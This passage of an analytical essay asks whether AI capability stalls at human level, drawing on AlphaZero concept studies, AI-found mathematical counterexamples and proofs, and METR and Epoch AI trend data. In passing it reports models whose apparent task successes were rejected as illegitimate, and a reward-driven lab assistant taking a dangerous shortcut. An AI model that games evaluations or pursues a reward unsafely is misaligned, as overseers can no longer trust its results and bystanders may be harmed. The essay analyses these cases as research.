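Wen objects that someone still has to turn those measurements into rewards, so a shortage of well-designed rewards would replace the shortage of text. In one of Wen's examples, an automated lab assistant is told to complete an enzyme test efficiently. The sample turns acidic, and the assistant quickly adds a concentrated base, which could splash corrosive liquid or destroy the enzyme with heat. Engineers can add penalties for spills and high temperatures, but they would have to think of every such danger, again for each new kind of work.

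Wen proposes that agents act to reduce their uncertainty and bring about outcomes they prefer, instead of maximizing an external reward. This may not remove the difficulty, because someone must still specify the preferences, including the one against spilling corrosive liquids. The objection is still a good one, and it explains why learning from experience has gone furthest in games, mathematics and programming, where the rules already define success.

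### Does imitation hold a system back?

Steven Byrnes makes a stronger claim about imitation, that including it in a future kind of AI would hinder the system. Pre-training a language model on text in which people say X in situation Y makes the model more likely to say X in situation Y itself. A sensible person who hears a colleague say something odd may instead ask what he means. If a module in her brain made her repeat whatever she heard in similar situations, Byrnes expects that she would learn less. He thinks it is useful for her to predict what her colleague would say, but a language model's predictions are also its actions.

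A reader replied that people do learn by imitation, and that human games and rules of thumb had helped programs play Go and chess nearly as well as people. These programs also took many years to pass through the range of human ability. Byrnes partly accepted the comparison, likening today's language models to the early Go programs and a future kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors. The reader pointed out that language models would then automate a large share of human work before the new kind of AI arrived.

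The AlphaGo programs provide some evidence on both sides. AlphaGo Master started with human games and then learned by self-play. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from imitation did not hold it at human level. AlphaGo Zero later beat it 89–11, which fits Byrnes's view. But Master also used hand-written features of the board and Zero didn't, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of imitation.

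Imitating human text currently gives language models their first successes, as self-play did for AlphaGo Zero. A network that started by producing random tokens would never write a correct proof for a checker to reward. Byrnes could be right that a better learning method would not need human text, but with current methods there would be no successes to reinforce without it.

### Tasks that nobody can check quickly

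If a plateau ends because models can learn from results, they might stay near human level for longer on tasks without clear results. Cotton-Barratt expected AI to reach and pass human level at good software engineering fairly early because success is easy to measure. He thought research and executive work would be harder, since it may take years to find out whether a research direction or a company's strategy was good. AlphaGo Zero finished 19 games a second, while a three-year drug trial gives one result.

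Human judgment can partly replace an automatic check. People can often recognise work that they couldn't have produced, as readers do with novels, so a model that learns from their ratings may come to write better than the raters. This stops working when the raters can't tell which answer is better. For example, doctors who can't tell which of two treatment plans will save more patients may prefer the one with the clearer explanation. Training on their ratings would improve the explanations but leave the treatments about as good as before. Cotton-Barratt made the related prediction that models would quickly become good at persuasive writing, because data on how audiences react is plentiful. If so, a model could surpass humans at persuading people before it surpasses them at being right.

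Skills learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to other work. Sun and colleagues tested this with programs that simulate bouncing balls. Models that had practised with rotating containers and rotating objects separately could often handle both together. They did much worse when a problem required an unfamiliar kind of solution, such as recognising that a ball's starting position would make it repeat the same path forever. These skills transferred between programming tasks, which are much more alike than programming and running a company.

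But slow feedback limits people too. A chief executive may make only a few dozen major decisions in a career and never learn how the alternatives would have turned out. People may therefore perform far below what is possible in such work, and an AI system that advised thousands of companies could see more outcomes in a year than an executive does in a lifetime. It would still have to wait for those outcomes and separate the effects of its advice from luck and the economy. Progress would probably be uneven even within one job. A model might write the statistical code for a drug trial better than any specialist, but choose which drug to test only about as well as specialists do until the trial results came in.

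## Whether AI systems have formed concepts that people lacked

A machine can do what no person could while using only concepts that people already have, so superhuman performance is weak evidence that a system has new ones. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and had a computer check them. Nobody could have done all that checking reliably by hand, yet every definition in the proof came from people. This counts against the plateau argument, according to which a model has to go beyond the concepts people have put into words before it can get far past human level.

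A new concept can also matter more than the result it first appears in. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis says the real innovation in one of his preprints was the language behind a theorem, especially two definitions. He reused one of the definitions in another paper, and the language also appeared in a 700-page book.

### Tests for a new concept

In an online debate about when AGI will arrive, a reader asked a sceptic what a language model would have to do to change the sceptic's mind. One suggestion was to solve a mathematical problem by introducing a definition that people find compelling and useful.

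The sceptic replied that a short script could print thousands of definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", and that a few would probably be new and useful by luck. A model that had been the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature would be far more impressive. The sceptic would be most alarmed by a model that produced concepts about as good as a human scientist's, about as often, in a field that needed them.

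A new concept should also be absent from the training data, which is hard to establish when the data contains trillions of tokens and may include the idea under another name. The sceptic proposed removing everything about angular momentum from a model's training text, leaving in ordinary momentum and rotation, and testing whether the model could work out the missing idea from examples. The sceptic decided on reflection that this experiment was badly specified. Textbooks now define angular momentum using the cross product, but physicists had worked out angular momentum in detail long before anyone wrote that operation down, so it isn't clear whether the cross product should be removed too, or how many other later ideas should be.

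Another test is whether the concept's definition shortens many proofs, or helps solve problems nobody had in mind when they wrote it. A definition that shortens only one proof is just an abbreviation. The last test is whether people can learn the concept and then perform better. Improvement is good evidence that the concept is real, but a lack of it proves little, since a concept could be useful to a machine and too complicated for a person.

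### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered much of what people already knew about chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the network, although it had not been trained on human games.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, with the irrelevant parts removed. They represented each concept as a vector, a list of weights to apply to the activations of AlphaZero's neural network.

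The team found these vectors using AlphaZero's search, which compares a preferred line of play with lines it rejects. They looked for a vector that scores positions in the preferred line higher than those in the rejected lines while using as few activations as possible. Suppose a position in the preferred line has activations (2, 5, 1) and its counterpart in a rejected line has (2, 3, 4). The vector (0, 1, 0) uses only the second activation and gives them scores of 5 and 3. The team applied this method to positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late in training.

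The next step, which removed 97.6% of the candidates, tested whether another network could learn them. For each concept, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on less than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. A concept passed only if this student network learned more from its positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

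The researchers then tested each remaining vector for novelty by trying to rebuild it from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of them. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

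| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four participants' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants.

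The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to distrust the natural move in puzzles from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level look for surprising moves anyway. A second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped separate the two explanations, as a similar comparison did for the student networks.

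What the grandmasters learned was partly familiar to them. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn beside the king, then retreated it to the same square. This weakness let White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they rarely give up a queen for a slow, long-term advantage. One grandmaster called a plan based on the same concept useful but "not natural".

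Schut and colleagues count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, so their result doesn't show that AlphaZero has ideas that share nothing with existing human knowledge. They suggest that people develop fixed expectations about which concepts matter in a given position, while AlphaZero developed its own. They also point out that describing a concept in words will make it sound familiar, because the words already refer to older ideas.

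In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another chess network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may hold the familiar ones in a form the researchers' method couldn't read, as happened with the first linear probes of the Othello network.

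### The unit distance problem

In mathematics, experts can read an AI system's proof and see which ideas it uses. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given n points on a flat surface. He had an arrangement in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that nothing does much better, so that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, for a fixed ε greater than zero.

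In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) published a shorter version of the proof and their separate opinions of it. In their version ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but that is enough to disprove the conjecture, which rules out any fixed positive ε.

Erdős's arrangement is a square grid. It works because some numbers are the sum of two squares in several ways. Since 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², a point well inside a large grid has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, and shrinking the grid fivefold turns those distances into 1. The number 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways, which gives such a point 24 neighbours at the same distance.

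Grid points can also stand for numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. These belong to a number field, a number system made by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the fractions. Every number field has a degree, which is 2 for this one and can be arbitrarily high for others.

To improve on the grid, the model kept the limit on the size of the numbers fixed and let the degree of the field grow. The obvious approach is to pick another field and take larger and larger sets of points from it. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that this gives Erdős's bound again whichever field one picks, so a mathematician who tried it would see no reason to go on.

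That required an infinite sequence of fields with the right properties, which Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to construct in the 1960s. Other researchers had already used such sequences to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. Another important step resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The new idea was to let the degree grow in this problem.

Jacob Tsimerman had already looked briefly for a counterexample using number fields and thought of increasing the degree, but he considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of effort looking for one.

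Thomas Bloom explains why nobody did. A good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove something Erdős believed, think other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough of the relevant number theory to finish. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. A model trained on the literature of every field, and for which a failed attempt matters little, can meet all four much more often.

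The proof introduces no new notion comparable to curvature, and Bloom says it contains no powerful new geometric tools. Arul Shankar calls it a very "human" proof, though he also credits the model with original and ingenious ideas. The technique does well on the other tests, because people learned something from the model that they could use elsewhere. Sawin simplified the argument, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that he then used the approach to find an even better solution. Bloom, Sawin and others later used similar techniques to solve the sum-product conjecture, another of Erdős's problems.

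### How long a hint an expert would need

Timothy Gowers first heard about the result in a video call and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it, because a proof seemed to need a major new idea, while a machine might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

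He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by how much help an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient set of hints takes k bits and the remaining work takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t. The 2^k term reflects that an expert without the hints could find them by trying every sequence of k bits.

For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. That hint is only one bit of information, but it is more helpful than a typical bit because almost everyone expected a proof. A later hint, which Sawin supplied, would be to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping certain primes small. Gowers guesses that the full set of hints is fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a closely related problem, about the number of distinct distances among n points, would need a considerably longer set because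 it used several surprising ideas.

The 2^k term limits how much a system can gain by trying more hints. A system that tries a million times as many hints as a person gains only about 20 bits, since 2^20 is roughly a million. If an unfamiliar concept takes 200 bits to spell out in terms of familiar ones, finding it by blind search would take about 2^200 tries, which is infeasible. Good judgment about which hints to try first helps far more. A good new concept also helps far more, because once it has a name, an expert can refer to it in a few bits.

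Gowers looked for signs that AI systems explore possible hints less efficiently than people and found nothing obvious in the model's written reasoning. He bet that AI mathematics was not about to plateau, and guessed that AI would soon be good at formulating definitions and building theories as well.

### The Jacobian counterexample

Daniel Litt wrote in the same collection that AI had so far had minimal impact on his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, though he didn't expect that to last. Two months later, work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, one of the best-known problems in algebraic geometry. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it on 20 July 2026. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified it the same day with the proof checker Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian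 Conjecture* (2026).

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. It states that if such a map is invertible near every point, it is invertible as a whole. The counterexample turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

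The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse overall. But its Jacobian determinant, which measures how it stretches volume near each point, is −2 everywhere. Because the determinant is never zero, the map is invertible near every point.

Anyone who knows some calculus can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but Terence Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* why a brute-force search would be unlikely to find it. For general polynomials of the same degree, about 1,300 coefficients of the Jacobian determinant would all have to be zero, while each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

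Mathematicians soon found an explanation that makes the formula look less miraculous. Tao's version starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) comes from three different pairs: t − 1 with t² − 5t + 6, t − 2 with t² − 4t + 3, and t − 3 with t² − 3t + 2. The cubic alone therefore doesn't determine the pair. But if the two factors have no root in common, changing them slightly moves the roots only slightly, so it is still clear which root belongs to the linear factor. Multiplication is then invertible near each pair, after a suitable rescaling, but not as a whole.

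This set of pairs has too many dimensions and the wrong shape, so the final step is to take a three-dimensional slice of it. A well-chosen slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

This case produced a new object, but the ideas in Tao's explanation, including the resultant (a standard test for whether two polynomials share a root), are old. The compression also came from the explanation rather than the original formula, and Tao wrote the explanation, using a chatbot to discuss the problem and check calculations.

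But an explanation found afterwards doesn't show how Fable arrived at the map. The model may have used the same picture, a cleverly narrowed search, or a concept of its own. When people can check an answer in a few minutes, they don't need a record of the ideas behind it to be convinced.

### More than counterexamples

Both of these results refuted a conjecture, which a lucky construction can be enough to do, but AI systems have also contributed to a proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. These included arguably the most famous one in mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved it on 20 November 2026.

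This removes much of the comfort that Gowers took from the word "disproof". It doesn't by itself show that the systems have new concepts, because a proof can be a long and skilful arrangement of known ones. Finding out which ideas went into a proof requires reading it closely.

### Better use of old concepts, or new ones?

On one reading, the strongest systems have started to move beyond human concepts. AlphaZero's plans surprised world champions, though the champions could learn to find more of them. In one late layer of the network, the representations of positions from AlphaZero's own games varied in about 5% more independent ways than those of positions from grandmasters' games. Schut and colleagues take this as a sign of extra concepts. On this view, the mathematical results look familiar partly because people read them only after a system has written them in the language of human mathematics.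 If an unfamiliar concept guided the search, it would leave little trace in the finished proof.

The other reading is that these systems use human concepts better than people do. They draw on more fields, keep going where a person would give up, and waste less time assuming that a famous conjecture is true. This fits the unit distance proof very well, since the experts could trace its parts to earlier work and one of them had considered the central step himself. It fits AlphaZero's queen sacrifice fairly well. This reading is better supported for language models because AlphaZero, unlike them, never learned from human text and so had no human concepts to use.

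The two readings are less opposed than they seem. Another participant in the debate about AGI argued that creativity is mostly combining concepts, and that very clever people have better building blocks and search through them more efficiently. Angular momentum combines position and momentum, and it became a concept of its own because physicists kept finding uses for it. By that standard, letting the degree of a number field grow may be becoming a new concept in discrete geometry, since it has already helped with a second famous problem.

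Another participant thought that new concepts hardly mattered for how powerful AI could become. People rarely invent important ones, and those spread slowly, so a sufficiently skilful user of existing concepts could be far more capable than any person. The sceptic replied that language models weren't skilful users of existing concepts. After the results of 2026, that objection no longer holds in mathematics. The results also count against the third premise of the plateau argument, because models did better than the best specialists on these problems without any clear sign of concepts that people lacked.

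In other cases, the missing concept may be the whole difficulty. Doctors in the 1970s could not have cured most stomach ulcers by reasoning more skilfully about stress and acid, because they didn't know that bacteria caused them. It also won't be obvious straight away when an AI system supplies such a concept. Other mathematicians showed the value of Bessis's definitions by what they later did with them, and mathematicians have had only a few weeks to use a definition that a model wrote in November 2026.

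## What the capability record shows

AI systems have solved mathematical problems that the best specialists had failed to solve, so their level isn't a ceiling for current training methods in mathematics. Progress may still have slowed on the way to that level, as the plateau argument predicts.

A ceiling at human level would appear in the record as a slowdown with no recovery. A pseudo-plateau would appear as fast progress, then a slowdown in models that learn mainly by imitation, then fast progress again once developers changed their method. Without the first fast stretch, the record would show only an acceleration. If human level has no special role, the pace may still change, but at points unrelated to human ability.

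The best candidate for a pseudo-plateau is the period from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to late 2024, when it released o1, its first reasoning model (one trained to write out long chains of steps before answering).

### Time horizons from GPT-4 to o1

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete, mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the tasks six times and fits a curve for the probability of success, p:

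p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute one. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

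Most of the figures below come from METR's January 2026 re-estimate of 14 models' horizons on a larger set of 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The figure for o1 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and METR's current figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last column shows what each horizon would have been if GPT-4's had doubled every 196 days, the average pace METR found from 2019 onwards.

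| Model | Released | Horizon in minutes (confidence interval) | On the long-run trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | 8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 (3–10) | 16 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 | 33 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 (74–201) | 52 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 (117–480) | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 (170–729) | 114 |
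| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 720 | 148 |

OpenAI's models appear to show a short pseudo-plateau. They hardly improved for 14 months, and by May 2024 they were at a third of the trend level. o1 then returned to the trend in a single step, and later models rose far above it.

The flat part rests on three models whose estimated horizons have wide confidence intervals. If GPT-4's true horizon was 1.6 minutes and GPT-4o's was 10, the horizon doubled about every five months, with no slowdown. That case is extreme, because an unlucky choice of tasks would tend to push both estimates in the same direction. But the choice of tasks does affect the results. On METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the horizons were 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, 8.5 for GPT-4 Turbo and 9.2 for GPT-4o. Growth was still well below the trend, but GPT-4 Turbo clearly improved on GPT-4 instead of tying with it.

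The jump to o1 is also less impressive than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the earlier flatness a little more puzzling, because a small gain in ability should have raised the horizon a lot in that range.

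A bigger problem for the plateau argument is that the flat stretch came at tasks that take a professional four minutes, which are far below the limit of what the best specialists have written down. GPT-4 was also far behind specialists on hard science questions. Its factual knowledge and prose were much closer to human level, but METR's tasks don't measure those.

### The capabilities index before and after 2024

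Epoch AI, a research group, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has no natural units, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Globaia, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 to 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026.

| Model | Released | Score | Points per year since previous row |
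|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 122 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 19 |

The scores may not be exactly comparable, because Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November 2026 (*Our latest work*). The difference in pace is too large for the change to matter much.

Epoch AI fitted trends to the best scores on the index, using data it had extended back to December 2021. It found growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards, so the year after GPT-4 doesn't stand out as slower than the period before it. However, Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The index shows slow progress and then fast progress, without the earlier fast stretch that a pseudo-plateau needs.

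Epoch AI's method for detecting accelerations could have missed a pseudo-plateau. Epoch AI acknowledges that the method assumes a single change of pace, and a pseudo-plateau has two, a slowdown and then an acceleration.

The timing only partly fits a change in training method. The fitted acceleration came five months before OpenAI previewed o1. Epoch AI also finds a similar but smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, which it dates to October 2024. It says both accelerations roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. Developers may have been using more reinforcement learning before they marketed any model as a reasoning model.

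Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checking how well they predicted the later part. On the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics tests, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

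That supports the claim that a new method changed the pace of progress. It gives less support to the claim that the old method was reaching its limits, since a straight line fitted the older kind of model well. But only one of the eight curves, a line with one bend, could have shown that kind of model slowing down, so the analysis was poorly suited to finding a plateau.

A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems. They get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained models for such conditions, and adds that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

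### Other explanations for the slow stretch

Developers may simply not have trained anything much bigger than GPT-4 for a while. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, comes closest to testing this because it was much larger and didn't write out long reasoning. Ruthenis called it subtly better than GPT-4, particularly at writing and emotional intelligence, and added that it had reportedly fallen short of OpenAI's expectations, though it slightly exceeded Ruthenis's own.

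The scaling law predicts roughly this kind of subtle improvement. Ruthenis assumes that half a version number means ten times the computation. With exponents of about 0.35, ten times the computation, split evenly between parameters and text, leaves 10^(−0.35/2), or about 67%, of the removable loss. This fraction would be the same at any level of ability. By the same convention, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 used a hundred times the computation and left 45%, so people were comparing GPT-4.5's improvement with that from a step twice as large on a logarithmic scale. GPT-4.5's lukewarm reception is therefore as consistent with ordinary diminishing returns as with a plateau near human level.

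Later evidence also counts against explaining the apparent plateau by a gap in training runs alone. Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* that several developers had by then completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but none had produced a very large jump in capability.

Falling prices are a better explanation for the flat horizons. OpenAI charged a third as much for input text with GPT-4 Turbo as with GPT-4, and a sixth as much with GPT-4o. Delivering the same ability at a sixth of the price is progress, but a chart of the best horizon doesn't show it. The table of horizons also leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model that came out a month after GPT-4o and was better at programming. This omission probably exaggerates both the flat stretch and o1's part in ending it.

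Test saturation explains little here. GPT-4 left limited room for improvement on school and professional exams, but it failed most of the many tasks in METR's task set that took people hours.

How flat the stretch looks also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does, so nobody can say whether one gain was bigger than another. In METR's figures, the horizon grew by 36 minutes between GPT-4 and o1, and by 400 minutes in the ten weeks between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so all of 2023 and 2024 looks flat when growth is counted in minutes. When it is counted in doublings, only the first 14 months, from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, look flat. No change of scale can make a completely level stretch rise, but progress in those months was only slow, so another scale could make it look fast.

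### How long AI took to cross the human range

AI has often taken a long time to get from beginner to champion level. In chess it took 30 years, from 1967, when MIT's Mac Hack played in amateur tournaments, to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In Go it took 48 years, from 1968, when a program by Albert Zobrist beat a novice, to 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

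On other tasks, programs crossed the human range much faster. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, a lightly practised person made errors on about 12% of pictures and a well-practised one on about 5%. Programs went from matching the first person to beating the second between 2013 and 2015. On hard science questions, GPT-4 was only a little better than educated people from outside the field, and within three years the leading models had passed the specialists.

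A long passage through the human range doesn't show that AI slows down at human level. Chess programs took three decades to go from amateur to champion because that range is wide, even though Deep Blue relied on calculating huge numbers of positions rather than copying people's moves. In Go, AlphaGo Zero crossed the whole range within 36 hours of training. The time depends heavily on the method and the computation available, so to tell whether progress slows at human level, a forecaster has to compare the pace inside the human range with the pace just below it, using the same method.

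### The record up to December 2026

METR's time horizons became less informative as models improved. In May 2026, METR added a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, and that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks over eight hours because the models had not completed them legitimately. If the tasks had stayed the same, measured time horizons would have leveled off within months, regardless of what the models could do.

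The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in those times could raise or lower individual horizons by a factor of 2.3.

In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update shows continued exponential improvement in some capabilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

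METR also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, growth was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

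METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The shape of the recent rise is also in dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, though the public models alone could support that account. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits quite well. Mythos was Anthropic's largest family of models. If size caused much of the jump, bigger models were still bringing large gains, although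 reinforcement learning could have contributed too.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal index had kept rising at a steady rate, which is not a plateau. The two companies disagree about whether progress has accelerated, but both report that it has continued.

The clearest weaknesses are in work that takes judgment. In METR's update, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward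 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

This pattern fits the argument that models improve fastest where training can reward results. It doesn't yet show a plateau in judgment, because a low score at one date can't show whether scores have stopped rising.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2023, Cotton-Barratt forecast that developers would turn to a new method and that progress would slow. Developers did turn to a new method, but the pace of progress on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled.

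Newport asked in August 2025 whether AI might not get much better than GPT-5. Fifteen months later, the best score on the index was 24 points higher, a larger gain than the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

Ruthenis's 2025 forecast is harder to assess because it made many separate predictions. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to make models reliable at some fixed tasks without generalising much to work that is hard to check. The results on judgment suggest that this was at least partly right. Ruthenis also expected that longer reasoning wouldn't lead to AI solving mathematics, and that reports of AI producing innovations by itself would prove misleading. The 2026 proofs refute the prediction about innovations and count heavily against the one about mathematics. Ruthenis had usefully stated in advance that solving mathematics might invalidate the rest of the forecast.

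Ruthenis also claimed that models were still as bad at staying on target through long tasks as in the days of GPT-3.5. A horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 is strong evidence that this changed. Ruthenis objected that METR's tasks are unrealistically tidy, and METR agrees that they are cleaner than most paid work. But the tasks were equally tidy when GPT-4's horizon was only a few minutes.

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt predicted in 2025 that people would broadly acknowledge a plateau in language models by the end of 2027. Lunt distinguished shallow thinking, which includes recall and step-by-step logic, from deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes new and useful connections. Lunt thought models had improved only at shallow thinking, partly because they compress their working state into one token at a time. Lunt also predicted that AI would produce important scientific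 breakthroughs only by accident and would not meaningfully improve itself. There is a year left, but both of these related predictions already look wrong.

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. METR later estimated about three and a half hours for GPT-5, the best model that month. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, so the fast forecast was wrong by much less than the forecasts of a plateau.

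### Current forecasts

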